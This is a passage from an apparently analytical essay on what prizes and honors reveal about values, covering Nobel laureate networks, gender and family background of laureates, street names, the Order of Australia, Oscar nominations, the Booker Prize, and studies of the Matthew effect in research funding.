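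Ma and Uzzi's network raises the same problem. Of the 2,034 prizewinners whose training and co-authors they could trace, 1,504 (74 percent) belonged to one cluster. In a network wired at random, an average of fewer than two links per person would connect that share of people, so the cluster's size alone doesn't show that prizewinners form a closed circle.

Dolton and Tol (2026), in *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026*, allow a partial comparison of winners and non-winners in economics. They mapped the co-authors of laureates and of serious candidates who had not won. About 90 percent of the 1,619 people in this network belonged to one cluster, so membership does little to distinguish the winners.

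Close academic ties between laureates are more informative than distant ones. Tol counts 360 pairs of laureates in which one taught the other, far more than chance would produce when so few scientists win. This may be because the best students choose the best professors, because those professors teach them well, or because laureates nominate their former students. Tol says his data can't separate excellence from nepotism. Unequal access could add to any of these effects, since students who never join a laureate's laboratory can't benefit from the laureate's teaching or nomination.

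For about forty years, a growing share of Nobel laureates have had neither a teacher nor a fellow student who won. This is compatible with Ma and Uzzi's finding that fewer scientists now win a larger share of all prizes, because those scientists could still come from a wider range of laboratories.

### Whether it helps to work with a laureate

If connections win prizes, scientists who have worked with laureates should win more often, but studies disagree about whether they do.

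Ma and Uzzi studied what predicted how many prizes a prizewinning scientist would win, controlling for citations, number of publications, team size, university rank, field and decade of graduation. Scientists with a prizewinning adviser tended to win more prizes, and those with a prizewinning co-author tended to win fewer. Among scientists who worked in large teams and had a prizewinning adviser, the chance of winning more than one prize was 79 percent without a prizewinning co-author and 73 percent with one. Ma and Uzzi had found the same two tendencies in an earlier draft that used a different statistical model.

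Advisers may pass on skill to their students or lobby for them. The more famous co-author could also get most of the credit for joint work (the Matthew effect). Controlling for citations doesn't show which explanation is right, since citations also partly measure fame.

Chemistry World reports that Zikang Zhao of Nanjing University and colleagues analyzed Nobel nominations in physics from 1930 to 1970 and found that scientists who had worked alongside laureates were less likely to win. Zhao suggests that collaboration brings visibility but also an "independence ceiling", because the Academy may doubt how much of the work was the junior partner's own.

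In computer science the association is the opposite. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) compared researchers who had won several prizes, one prize or none. Those with several had worked with prizewinners more often before their first prize, and had started earlier in their careers. Talented students may attract famous collaborators, learn from them or benefit from their influence, and students at leading universities have more chances to meet such people.

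The results for economics are mixed. Tol's earlier study *Nobel begets Nobel* (2022) found that candidates who had studied under laureates were less likely to win than other candidates. Using more data and more variables, Dolton and Tol found no clear effect of having a laureate as an adviser, but they did find that candidates who had written papers with laureates were more likely to win. They suggest mentoring, nepotism or a tendency for good economists to work together as explanations, but they can't distinguish between these with their data.

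| Study | People compared | Prizewinning adviser | Prizewinning collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* | Computer scientists with and without prizes | Not reported separately | More likely to win |
| Chemistry World, on Zhao and colleagues | Scientists in the physics nomination records | Not reported separately | Less likely to win |
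| *Nobel begets Nobel* | Candidates for the economics prize | Less likely to win | Not reported |
| Dolton and Tol | Candidates for the economics prize | No clear effect | More likely to win |
| Ma and Uzzi | Scientists with at least one prize | More prizes | Fewer prizes |

Some of the disagreement may come from whom each study compares. Suppose merit is a whole number from 1 to 10, with every number equally common, and only scientists with a merit of 10 win. Nominators put forward anyone with a merit of at least 9, but require only a 6 for colleagues of laureates. Nominees without a laureate colleague then have a merit of 9 or 10, and half of them win. Nominees with a laureate colleague have a merit from 6 to 10, and one in five wins.

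Among these nominees, working with a laureate seems to cut the chance of winning by more than half, even though it had no effect on who won and the nominators were biased in favor of laureates' colleagues. A group can therefore appear to be at a disadvantage among nominees even when nominators favored it. *Nobel begets Nobel* reports that candidates for the economics prize were more likely to win if their doctorates came from smaller and less prestigious programs. This fits the same explanation, since those candidates may have had to be better to become candidates at all.

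In economics, having a former student who has already won is one connection that is consistently associated with winning. Eight economics laureates won after their students did. Dolton and Tol suspect lobbying, since past laureates can nominate and may feel that their teachers deserve the same honor. But the pattern could also arise because a student's prize draws attention to the earlier work the student built on, and because good teachers tend to have good students. The nominations that could show whether laureates lobbied for their teachers remain secret.

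### Waiting for a turn

Even a widely admired candidate may have to wait until the committee gets to their field. Dolton and Tol argue that the economics prize rotates among branches of economics in a partly predictable way. Assar Lindbeck, who chaired the committee for 15 years, wrote that rotation was its policy. If so, a prize for game theory one year and econometrics the next doesn't show which field the committee values more.

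The statistical evidence for rotation is weaker than it looks. Dolton and Tol divide economics into 14 fields, which gives 196 possible moves from one year's field to the next, but they observe only 57 moves. They estimate their preferred model partly from the same awards they use it to explain. When they used only earlier awards to predict each new one, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. Lindbeck's own account is therefore better evidence that the committee rotated the prize among fields.

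The same study shows why citations can't simply replace a prize jury's judgment. Candidates whose best-known paper had more citations were more likely to win, but among candidates with similarly successful individual papers, those with more total citations were less likely to win. The committee seems to reward a few important papers more than a long and widely cited career. Before 2005, citations had no detectable effect, although this may partly reflect poor data, since many early laureates were known for books that the citation database leaves out.

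### Women among nominees and laureates

Nobel Prizes in the sciences and economics have gone to 769 laureates since 1901, 30 of them women. *Women and the Nobel Prize in the sciences* (Lunnemann and Jauffred, 2026) estimated how many women to expect if gender made no difference. It treated each laureate as a random draw from the senior faculty in the field 15 years earlier, because prizes usually reward old work. If women held 10 percent of those posts, each laureate was assigned a 10 percent chance of being a woman.

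Women have won less often than this method predicts. The estimated probability that they were not at a disadvantage was close to zero in economics, below 2 percent in medicine, below 4 percent in physics and about 13 percent in chemistry. Assuming a delay of 20 years instead raises the estimates to about 10 percent for medicine and 27 percent for chemistry. The method also relies on American faculty numbers that begin in 1973 and had to be extrapolated back to 1901 for the older prizes.

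Women made up 13 percent of nominees in medicine and 8 percent in chemistry, according to a report in *Science* cited by Lunnemann and Jauffred. With so few women nominated, even a fair committee would choose few, so the shortfall of women among winners doesn't show that the committees prefer men. Lunnemann and Jauffred conclude that most of the selection probably happens before nomination. Nominators may overlook women, or women may face barriers earlier in their careers.

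Dolton and Tol found no significant difference between male and female candidates for the economics prize. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because only three women have won it, the first in 2009.

In the older nomination records, women gave a larger share of their nominations to women than men did. In Gallotti and De Domenico's data, women made 229 nominations and gave 56 of them, or 24 percent, to women. Men gave women 740 of their 15,439 nominations, or 5 percent. When the researchers shuffled everyone's gender at random, the number of nominations from women to women fell to about 12. Favoritism could explain the difference, but so could women knowing more of the women in their field. Pooling the five prizes may also explain part of it, if women nominated mostly in fields with more female candidates.

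Women made up only 1.8 percent of the nominators, so their support for other women had little effect on the totals. Men nominated women only 44 fewer times than the shuffled data predicted. But the shuffle keeps the number of women in the network fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how many deserving women nobody nominated.

Many nominations don't guarantee a prize, though winners up to 1965 had received more on average (five) than other nominees (two). Larsson and Wyss (2026), in *Twenty-three nominations, yet no Nobel prize*, describe the case of Chien-Shiung Wu, whose experiment confirmed that nature can distinguish left from right. Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee won the 1957 physics prize for the theoretical work behind that discovery, but Wu never won a Nobel prize. Gender could have played a part, though men with many nominations have also missed out. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld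 received more nominations than anyone else, as Tol notes, and never won. A model trained only on winners would learn nothing about how highly many colleagues regarded Wu and Sommerfeld.

### The families laureates come from

Some of the selection happens in childhood. In *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences*, Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) found the occupations of the fathers of 715 of the 739 Nobel laureates in the sciences and economics from 1901 to 2023. They used American census data to rank each occupation by typical income and education, and adjusted the rankings for countries at other stages of development. The average laureate's father was at the 87th percentile for income and the 90th for education. If talent and opportunity were spread evenly, both figures would be 50. Professors, physicians and scientists were at least a hundred times as common among laureates' fathers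 as in the population.

The average income rank of laureates' fathers has fallen slowly, from the 92nd percentile at the start of the twentieth century to the 85th today. At that pace, laureates would have typical family backgrounds in about 600 years. Koutian Wu's *The Missing Scientists* (2026) reports the same estimate from a December 2025 revision of the study, which still covers 739 laureates.

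Differences between countries are larger and have hardly changed. When Novosad and colleagues ranked laureates' fathers against the whole world, the average father was at the 95th percentile. That average has fallen by only two points since 1901, too little to distinguish from chance. In this ranking, an American tailor in 1950 would have been at the 97th percentile and an Indian tailor at the 46th.

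Unequal access to schools and laboratories is the most natural explanation for these figures. Training at home would also produce them, since a scientist's child can learn early how research works, and so would favoritism toward people with family connections. Inherited ability may contribute too, but Novosad and colleagues doubt that it explains most of the gap. They cite a study of American inventors in which early school test scores, a rough measure of ability, accounted for less than a third of the difference between rich and poor children's rates of becoming inventors. They also argue that genes can't plausibly explain the gaps between countries.

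Female laureates came from even more privileged homes than male ones, with fathers at the 91st income percentile on average. Family resources may have helped them past barriers that stopped other women. The data included only 28 women, though, and some of the differences between them and the men were not statistically significant.

This pattern could arise even if the Nobel committees don't prefer the children of the rich. Novosad and colleagues think doctoral programs, grants and early awards each filter out people from poorer homes long before a Nobel committee could consider them. They think few of the missing scientists made great discoveries that went unrecognized, as happened to the physicist Lise Meitner. She received more than 40 nominations for her work on nuclear fission, but the prize went to her colleague Otto Hahn.

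Most of the people missing from Novosad and colleagues' data never got the chance to do prize-worthy work, so they don't appear in nomination archives or citation counts. Merton's "forty-first chair", by contrast, refers to scientists who did such work but won no prize. Even a perfectly fair jury can choose only among existing scientists, so it would still give many of its prizes to the children of doctors and professors.

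## Honors in public life and awards in the arts

Specialists award most scientific prizes, but cities and governments give honors in the name of all residents, so street names and national medals are an obvious place to look for a society's values.

### Whom four cities put on their street signs

In *Streetonomics*, Bancilhon, Constantinides and colleagues (2021) tried to measure the values of Paris, Vienna, London and New York from 4,932 streets named after people. For each street, they recorded the district, the date it was named, and the person's gender, occupation, country of origin, and dates of birth and death. The data for Paris came from Wikipedia and Wikidata, for Vienna from an online history of the city, and for New York from an urban planner's list. For London, they collected Wikipedia entries and had at least two paid online workers read each one. They sorted the occupations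 into 12 groups, such as artists, military officers and religious figures.

Among the people honored in Paris street names, military figures ranked first in the 1940s and 1950s but have since dropped to fifth, as the city honored more artists, writers and scientists. Vienna favors artists, while London favors royals, politicians and soldiers. Foreigners account for 44.6 percent of the names in Vienna, 14.6 percent in London, 10.9 percent in Paris and about 3 percent in New York. Bancilhon and colleagues conclude that street names "greatly reflect" how gender-biased a society is, which professions it considers elite and how much the rest of the world influences it.

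Some of these results have simpler explanations. In New York, 36 percent of the streets commemorate victims of the September 11 attacks and people who responded to them, which put business people and civil servants at the top of the city's ranking. A machine might wrongly conclude that New Yorkers especially admire those occupations, when the city was mourning its dead. New York also seems more focused on the recent past than the European cities, but its data begin in 1998, when the city started adding people's names to numbered streets. Most of the people on Paris's street signs were alive in the 1860s, when the city was expanding and needed many names. The coding compares a person's country of origin with the city's country, so some of Vienna's foreigners may have been subjects of the same emperor as the Viennese.

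The results for gender depend heavily on whether one counts new street names or all street names. The paper's main comparison uses the highest share that women reached among any one decade's new names, which was 54 percent in Vienna, 40 percent in London, 32 percent in Paris and 26 percent in New York. Among all the streets in the data, women's share is 20 percent in New York, 12 percent in Vienna, 10 percent in London and 6 percent in Paris. New York ranks last by peak share but first by overall share, partly because it has no stock of older names.

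Where most street names are old, the overall mix changes very slowly. Suppose a city has 1,000 streets named after people, 40 of them women, and names 20 more each decade, half of them after women. Women's share rises from 4 percent to 4.9 percent after ten years and takes 75 years to reach 10 percent. The share among new names is therefore a better guide to what current officials value, since the overall share mostly reflects the values of earlier officials.

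Coverage is another weakness. Bancilhon and colleagues checked 200 random streets in each city and found that about 30 percent of those in London were named after people. If that share holds across the city, their 770 London streets are about one in twenty of those named after people, and they are the ones Wikipedia's editors found worth describing. The paper gives women's share of the London sample as 10 percent in the text and 24 percent in a table. The Paris data stop in 2011, so they can't show the effect of the mayor's 2015 decision to rename several streets after women such as Nina Simone and Rosa Parks.

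Bancilhon and colleagues tested how complete their data were but didn't compare the names with a survey of attitudes or with public ratings of occupational prestige. Such ratings would be hard to compare with street names anyway, because they measure what people think of a typical painter or officer, while cities name streets after exceptional ones. A street's name also doesn't indicate how prominent the street is. Bancilhon and colleagues cite research showing that American cities have tended to give Martin Luther King's name to minor streets.

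### Saints' names and churchgoing in Spain

Spanish street names offer a better test. *What do street names tell us?*, by the economist Daniel Oto-Peralías, sets out three conditions for inferring values from street names. First, someone must have chosen the names to commemorate something, which rules out numbered streets and old descriptions of the landscape. Second, the choices must reflect the local community's priorities, which is more likely when an elected council makes them. Third, those priorities must reflect what people value. If a dictator chooses the names, streets named after saints may reflect only the dictator's piety, or even a last attempt to win back a population that is losing its faith.

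Oto-Peralías examined the names of about 700,000 Spanish streets from 2001 and calculated the share in each municipality that contained any of 53 religious words, such as "San" (saint) or "Virgen" (virgin). The share averaged about 12 percent. He then compared street names in each province with a survey that asked people whether they attended religious services at least once a month. The correlation was 0.52, so the names account for about 27 percent (0.52 squared) of the variation in churchgoing between provinces. The relationship remained after he allowed for income, historical inequality and regional languages. Municipalities with more religious names also had fewer separated and divorced people relative to married ones, even within the same province.

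Religious street names, a form of honor, agree with churchgoing, an independent measure, though far from closely. This agreement doesn't show that people today would choose these names. Provinces where clergy made up more of the population in the late eighteenth century have more religious street names now, so the names and churchgoing could agree because both result from the same history.

Oto-Peralías thinks Spain meets his second condition because councils have been democratically elected since 1979 and have had time to replace names that no longer suit their residents. But Bancilhon and colleagues report that four decades later, Madrid had only recently begun to replace names from the dictatorship. So old names can survive for a long time under governments that would never have chosen them. Renaming a street is good evidence that a city's current authorities reject the old honor, but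 keeping a name is weak evidence that anyone still approves of it.

Oto-Peralías recommends using street names to compare places and avoiding claims about any single town. A word list used to identify religious street names misses some and wrongly includes others. If these errors are similar everywhere, they matter less for comparing two towns than for estimating how religious one of them is.

### Who receives the Order of Australia

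National honors systems keep better records of how they choose recipients. The Order of Australia is the country's main honor for achievement and service, and its civilian division has four levels: Companion, Officer, Member and Medal. *The Australian Honours and Awards Branch Report 2017-21* (2021), from the Office of the Official Secretary to the Governor-General, describes the process. Anyone can nominate another person. Staff research each nomination, and a council of 19 then decides whom to recommend. Politicians propose 16 of the council's members, with state and territory leaders proposing eight and the prime minister the other eight. The remaining three sit on it because of the office they hold, such as chief of the defence force. The Governor-General, who represents the monarch, approves the awards.

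Women made up 38 percent of both nominees and recipients between mid-2016 and mid-2021. Nominations of women succeeded 72.9 percent of the time and those of men 71.1 percent. The Governor-General's office concludes that there is no evidence of inherent bias in the system. But the council could still be biased despite these similar rates if people nominate only women with unusually strong records, since those women should succeed more often than men.

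The number of nominations also depends on practical matters, such as how easy it is to submit one. In January 2018 the office introduced a fully working online form, and nominations rose by about half, from 1,878 in one financial year to 2,840 in the next. Australians' admiration for one another probably did not grow by that much over the same period.

The awards by field show how much depends on what one counts:

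| Field, mid-2016 to mid-2021 | Nominations considered | Awards | Share of awards at the top two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 4,940 | 3,428 | 3% |
| The arts | 591 | 472 | 8% |
| Education | 572 | 422 | 14% |
| Business and commerce | 448 | 283 | 24% |
| Information technology | 20 | 7 | 14% (one award) |

A machine that counted awards would infer that Australians value community work twelve times as much as business. But business recipients reach the top two award levels eight times as often as community recipients. The council may think business leaders achieve more, or it may give high levels to people with national reputations and low ones to people who serve a single town.

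Information technology received only seven awards in five years, although Australians spend heavily on it. One reason may be that the criteria, as listed in the office's *Council for the Order of Australia*, include a contribution beyond what one might reasonably expect through paid employment. A salary already rewards most of a programmer's work, but a volunteer who runs a food bank doesn't receive one. Honors of this kind go partly to work that the market doesn't reward, so they are not a ranking of everything a society wants. Spending isn't a complete ranking either, because it leaves out unpaid work like the volunteer's.

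Few people refuse these honors. Australians have declined 1.3 percent of offers since 1975. In Britain, according to Hansard (2003), the record of parliamentary proceedings, people refused about 2 percent a year and had returned 18 honors since 1997, compared with almost 18,500 granted. This shows that most people are willing to accept an honor, but not that the public agrees they deserve it.

Revocations are rarer still. Australia revoked 48 honors between 1975, when the system began, and mid-2021, and another 29 people resigned theirs. An ordinance limits the grounds on which the council can recommend revocation, so the number of revocations doesn't measure how many recipients Australians have stopped admiring.

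### What predicts an Oscar nomination

In the arts, judges are often colleagues of the people they judge. Actors who belong to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences choose the acting nominees for the Academy Awards, or Oscars, and then the whole membership votes on the winners. The Academy recruits its members from earlier nominees. In 2002 the acting branch had 1,315 members, about 2 percent as many as the Screen Actors Guild.

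Rossman, Esparza and Bonacich (*I'd Like to Thank the Academy, Team Spillovers, and Network Centrality*, 2009) studied what predicted Oscar nominations for acting. Their data cover 147,908 performances by 37,183 actors in films eligible between 1936 and 2005, counting only the ten highest-listed actors in each film. Just under 1 percent of the performances received a nomination.

Rossman and colleagues measured an actor's status by the order of names in film credits, which actors and studios negotiate fiercely. In *The Godfather, Part II*, Al Pacino's name comes before Robert Duvall's, and Duvall's before Diane Keaton's. They treated each actor as deferring to everyone listed higher. Outranking someone who usually outranks others counts for more, so Pacino gains more from being above Duvall than from being above a minor actor. As a check, they looked at 328 film actors who had appeared on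 the cover of *Entertainment Weekly*. These actors' average status was 1.7 standard deviations above that of film actors in general.

Actors were more likely to receive Oscar nominations if they had high status or worked with writers, directors or co-stars whom the Academy had nominated before. A typical actor had an estimated 0.58 percent chance of a nomination in a typical film and a 4.42 percent chance in a film at the 95th percentile for previously nominated collaborators. An actor at the 95th percentile for status, experience and past nominations had a 2.26 percent chance in a typical film and about a 24 percent chance in a film with exceptional collaborators. Rossman and colleagues had to adjust their model to get realistic probabilities, so the differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

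Rossman and colleagues compared films by the same actor, up to the one that brought a first nomination, and found that collaborators still mattered. An actor's fixed talent therefore can't explain the whole effect, even if good actors tend to work with good directors. But an actor might have improved, or been given a better part, by the time they work with a leading director.

It is harder to tell whether collaborators improve the performance or only its reputation. A good script gives an actor more to work with, but a famous director also makes voters more likely to watch the film and take it seriously. Some screenwriters banned under the Hollywood blacklist worked secretly behind other people's names, which gave researchers a rare chance to separate the two effects. Actors seemed to benefit from these hidden collaborations too, which suggests that skill mattered more than prestige, but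 there were too few cases to be sure. Personal ties to the voters are a less likely explanation, since Rossman and colleagues found similar results for the Golden Globes, where the voters aren't the actors' peers.

An acting nomination is therefore partly evidence about a team, although it names only one person. A reward model trained to prefer nominated performances would learn to favor well-connected productions as well as good acting. It would also favor films released late in the year, since those did better.

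The Academy's acting nominations are another example of how an honor can differ from what people pay for. The rules provide equal numbers of nominations for men and women, but these films had two performances by men for every one by a woman. A machine that read only the nominations would find equality and miss that studios hired twice as many men as women.

### Contests over who may define value

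In *Winning the Culture Game* (2002), the literary scholar James English treats a prize as a contest over who has the right to judge, whereas the studies discussed so far treat an honor as a judgment, good or bad, of the person who receives it. He builds on Bourdieu's idea that institutions make power look like merit, and his main case is the Booker Prize, a British award for novels.

The Booker began in 1968 with a prize of £5,000 and nearly failed. According to the organizers' private papers, publishers threatened to stop submitting books and people often declined to judge. In 1972 the winner, John Berger, used his acceptance speech to denounce the sponsor, an agribusiness company, for exploiting plantation workers in Guyana. He said he would give half his prize money to the London branch of the Black Panthers. Press coverage rose from about fifty stories in 1971 to two hundred in 1972.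 Publishers stopped complaining, prestigious judges became easier to find and the company renewed its support. Within about a decade of its near collapse, the Booker brought its winners more publicity, renown and sales than all other British literary prizes combined.

English argues that the scandals caused this success. Newspapers called the prize rubbish, a farce and an embarrassment, and every attack kept it in the public eye and raised its standing. The administrator, Martin Goff, understood and exploited this. Critics, sponsors, judges and authors could all gain from these disputes, because each could claim to be defending literature against the others.

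If English is right, hostile attention can give a prize prestige. A machine that counted press mentions as praise would have badly overestimated journalists' opinion of the Booker in 1972, but it would have correctly predicted that the prize was becoming more important. A prize's importance is therefore poor evidence that people agree with its choices.

English bases his account on the history of one prize and doesn't compare it with prizes that had scandals and still failed. Television could explain part of the rise, since the BBC began to broadcast the ceremony a few years later. But the archives support him on one point, because after three years of scandal the committee recorded that it was satisfied with the publicity. Whether winning such a prize changes how readers judge the book is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing winners with near-winners.

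### Official ideals and changes over time

One reply to these doubts is that a society's official ideals are also values. Bancilhon and colleagues suggest that a value system reflects both who people are and who they would like to be, and politicians describe honors in similar terms. According to the government's *UK celebrates community change-makers from across the UK*, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain's June 2026 honors list "speaks to the decent, hopeful country we are proud to be". A system that learned only from what people buy and do would miss the ideals they hold but fail to live up to.

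The reply is a good one as long as we treat the record as evidence of what officials want their city to stand for. Vienna publicly committed itself to an ideal when it gave women more than half of its newly named streets in the 2010s. The names are not evidence that women there already have equal standing, or that most residents share the ideal.

Changes in a record can also be informative when its levels are unreliable, provided its bias stays the same over time. If Wikipedia omitted half of the streets named after women in every decade, women's share would always be too low, but a large rise would still be visible. The decline of military names in both Paris and Vienna is therefore more convincing than their exact rank in either city. But the decline may be partly due to there being fewer new war heroes and war dead to commemorate.

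A change in procedure can produce a misleading trend. Women received 32.7 percent of Order of Australia awards in the financial year 2016–17 and 41.1 percent in 2020–21. In the list of June 2026 their share was again 32.7 percent, according to Per Capita's *Order of Australia Honours List* (2026). These figures can easily be misread as evidence that Australians came to value women's work more and then less.

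The Council of the Order of Australia (2026) gives a different explanation for the January list, which was also unbalanced. In earlier years, the council considered equal numbers of nominations for men and women, even though it received more for men. This created a large backlog of nominations for men, which the council now has to work through. In the January list, equal numbers of women and men became Companions, the highest level.

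Nominations are a better guide to public attitudes here than awards, because they don't depend on the order in which the council processes its files. But they do depend on who seeks them out. When the state of Victoria assigned staff to find more nominations of women, the number from that state rose.

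## Matched comparisons and natural experiments on the effects of recognition

Juries rarely award honors by lottery, so researchers studying how an honor affects a career look for non-winners so similar to the winners that chance could have reversed the result.

### Two ways to find a fair comparison

Matching pairs each prizewinner with a similar non-winner, or each of the winner's papers with a similar paper by a non-winner. Suppose Hana wins a prize, and one of her old papers goes from 10 citations a year to 16. The prize may have caused the rise, or her whole field may have grown. A researcher looks for a non-winner's paper from the same journal and year that was also getting 10 citations a year before Hana's prize. If that paper goes to 14, four of Hana's six extra citations would probably have come anyway, and the researcher credits the prize with the other two. Statisticians call this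 comparison of changes a difference-in-differences.

Researchers can match only on what they can measure. If the jury had read both papers and could tell that Hana's would prove more useful, the two extra citations would be evidence of the jury's good judgment, and the prize might have had no effect.

Regression discontinuity compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. Two psychologists introduced it in 1960 to study whether a public certificate of merit helped students who had scored just high enough on a test to receive one. Suppose a funder gives applicants scores evenly spread from 40 to 100 and funds everyone above 70. Better scientists score higher, and each extra point is associated with a half-percentage-point higher chance of winning a later grant. Receiving the first grant adds three percentage points. Funded applicants average 85 and the others 55, so their chances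 differ by 30 × 0.5 + 3 = 18 percentage points. Between applicants who scored 71 and 69, the difference is 2 × 0.5 + 3 = 4 points. The first grant therefore accounts for three-quarters of the gap near the cutoff, but only a sixth of the gap between all funded and unfunded applicants.

The comparison is fair as long as nobody can control exactly which side of the line an applicant lands on. It gives no direct evidence about applicants far from the line, for whom a grant might matter more or less. A grant also brings money, prestige and encouragement, so the gap at the line measures their combined effect.

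### Old papers by newly honored scientists

In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) used matching to test Merton's idea in its narrowest form, that the same work gets more credit when its author becomes more eminent. They studied scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of American biomedical research. Appointment is a major honor, and investigators add the institute's name to their affiliation on every paper. Appointment also brings a large research budget, which could improve their later papers, so Azoulay and colleagues counted citations to papers the scientists had published before they were appointed.

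The study compared 424 investigators appointed between 1984 and 2003 with 2,375 scientists who had won prizes for young researchers in the same fields. It matched 3,636 of the investigators' 7,469 papers with papers by the comparison scientists. The papers in each pair came out in the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had nearly the same number of citations up to the appointment. The investigator and the comparison scientist also held the same position in their author lists.

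The honor raised citations to these papers slightly in the year after the appointment, but citations then drifted back. Papers two or more years old showed little or no gain, while papers from the year just before the appointment received about three extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years. Comparison papers collected 68 citations on average, so the ten-year gain would lift such a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

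Among those recent papers, the boost was largest where readers would have found quality hardest to judge. It came to about 2.6 citations a year in less prestigious journals and half as much in more prestigious ones. Papers on new subjects gained about 2.3 a year, while those on established subjects gained too little to distinguish from zero. Investigators who were already highly cited gained almost nothing. This fits the theory that people rely on status signals when they can't easily judge the work itself.

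The same pattern could arise if the selection panel judged well. A paper published a year before the appointment has few citations to match on, so the panel may have recognized its quality before citation counts could reflect it. The panel's expertise would be most useful for new subjects and obscure journals, where the boost was largest. Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the extra citations didn't come from the scientific elite who sit on such panels. That makes it unlikely that panelists were just citing what they had read as judges, but they could still have chosen well.

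Other features of the design probably make the effect look smaller than it is elsewhere. The comparison scientists were already prizewinners, and the investigators were prominent before their appointment, so neither group had much to gain from another honor. The study also excludes, by design, the effects of the better students, equipment and access to journals that an honor can bring.

Azoulay and colleagues also used the more common method of matching scientists but not their work. They compared papers that investigators wrote after their appointment with papers by non-investigators who had similar records. The investigators' papers received about 10 more citations each, or 12 percent more. When the researchers also matched papers by journal, that advantage shrank by more than a third. Studies that match people without matching their work may therefore overstate the effect of status. The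 stricter comparison could instead understate it if editors of leading journals accept papers partly because the author is an investigator.

Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The abbreviation "et al." sometimes hid the names of people who had submitted proposals, effectively at random, so the study did not need to match proposals. People were less likely to download a proposal when the abbreviation hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one. Since hiding a name did not change the proposal's quality, the name itself had been attracting readers.

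### Just above and just below the funding line

An honored scientist can gain citations without anyone else losing them, but grant money is limited, so a funder that favors past winners must turn someone else away. The main Dutch research funder ranks recent PhDs who apply for an early-career grant of €250,000 and funds everyone above a fixed line. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the two lowest-ranked winners in these competitions with the two highest-ranked applicants who missed out.

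Applicants just above and just below the funding line had nearly identical scores, but 26 percent of those above it later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those below. After eight years, the applicants just above the line had received more than twice as much further funding, a gap of about €180,000 that doesn't include the original grant. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28 percent of them were full professors, compared with 19 percent of those just below. Applicants ranked next to each other on the same side of the line had similar success, so small differences in ability are unlikely to have caused the jump at the line.

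Part of the gap arose because people just below the line were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Only 40 percent of them applied, compared with 59 percent of those just above. Most of the others had stayed in Dutch academia but chose not to apply. Among applicants, 44 percent of those who had been just above the line won a grant, compared with 25 percent of those who had been just below. If the second group had applied as often as the first, with the same 25 percent success rate, about 15 percent of it would have won. The difference in application rates therefore explains at least 5 of the 16 percentage points, assuming that the people who did not apply were as good as those who did.

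Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality, or the grant may have given its holders time to write a better second proposal. Bol and colleagues can't separate these explanations. But they found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so the money didn't produce a measurably stronger record for later reviewers to reward.

Applicants who placed higher in the early rankings had more publications and citations both before and after the competition, so the reviewers could to some extent tell strong applicants from weak ones. But they couldn't reliably separate applicants at the cutoff, where the decision had large consequences.

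### A larger study with a smaller effect

The Dutch result came from one programme. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain.

In the larger dataset, 26 percent of people who had won early-career funding later won more from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who had been turned down. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20 percent for those just above it and 18 percent for those just below, a difference of about 3 percentage points before rounding. Most of the 11-point gap therefore reflects differences that already existed between funded and unfunded applicants.

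Even the 3-point advantage from early funding is uncertain (p = 0.087). The near-line comparison covers 1,699 people, roughly 850 on each side, which gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points in either direction. The result is compatible with no effect or with an effect of 6 points, but not with the 16 points in the Dutch programme.

Most of these programmes had no fixed cutoff. Panels discussed the scores before deciding, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate the cutoff and then compare the five closest applicants on each side. The comparison would be biased if panels favoured some of those applicants for reasons that also helped them later, though the two groups looked nearly identical on the traits the researchers could check.

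To learn about applicants far from the funding cutoff, Traag and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the applications, estimating each person's quality from citations and review scores. In this model, an applicant of average quality had a 36 percent chance of applying again within five years after winning a grant and a 29 percent chance after a rejection. Reviewers didn't give past winners higher scores. If anything, they gave slightly lower ones, although that result changed with the model's assumptions. Past winners' advantage in these programmes therefore came mainly from being more likely to apply again.

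This explanation makes a grant record harder to interpret. A list of grant holders leaves out both someone who gave up after one rejection and someone whom reviewers rejected five times. A machine that learned from the list would treat them alike, although reviewers judged the first person only once.

The size of the effect also seems to depend on how a funder treats the applicants it rejects. The effect was weaker at Canada's federal health research agency, and Traag and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the bridge grants it gives to some highly ranked applicants who miss the funding cutoff. The study followed each applicant within only one funder, so it exaggerates the disadvantage of rejected applicants if they tend to take their next proposal elsewhere.

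The same data cast doubt on the idea that early failure makes scientists better. Wang and colleagues reported in 2019 that applicants who narrowly missed a grant and later reapplied had published more highly cited work in the meantime than those who had narrowly won. Traag and colleagues found this too, but only among people who reapplied. When they counted everyone near the funding cutoff, papers published after the decision had about the same citation impact in both groups. Rejected applicants probably reapply mostly when their work is going well, while funded ones reapply either way. The rejected applicants who reapply would then be an unusually strong group, even if rejection taught them nothing. A reviewer whose comments eLife published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* thought the criticism could have been stronger, since the setback effect seemed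 to come from just one of the six funders, in Austria.

The same reviewer said there was very strong evidence that the Matthew effect generalizes. That is fair for the model of all applications, in which the same effect on reapplying appeared at nearly every funder. The comparison of applications near the funding line depends on fewer assumptions, but it provides considerably weaker evidence.

### What winners were doing before they won

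Grants near the funding cutoff show what happens when a funder has to choose between applicants it can hardly tell apart. Prize juries may have more evidence for distinguishing candidates. In *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether prizewinners differ from equally successful scientists who didn't win.

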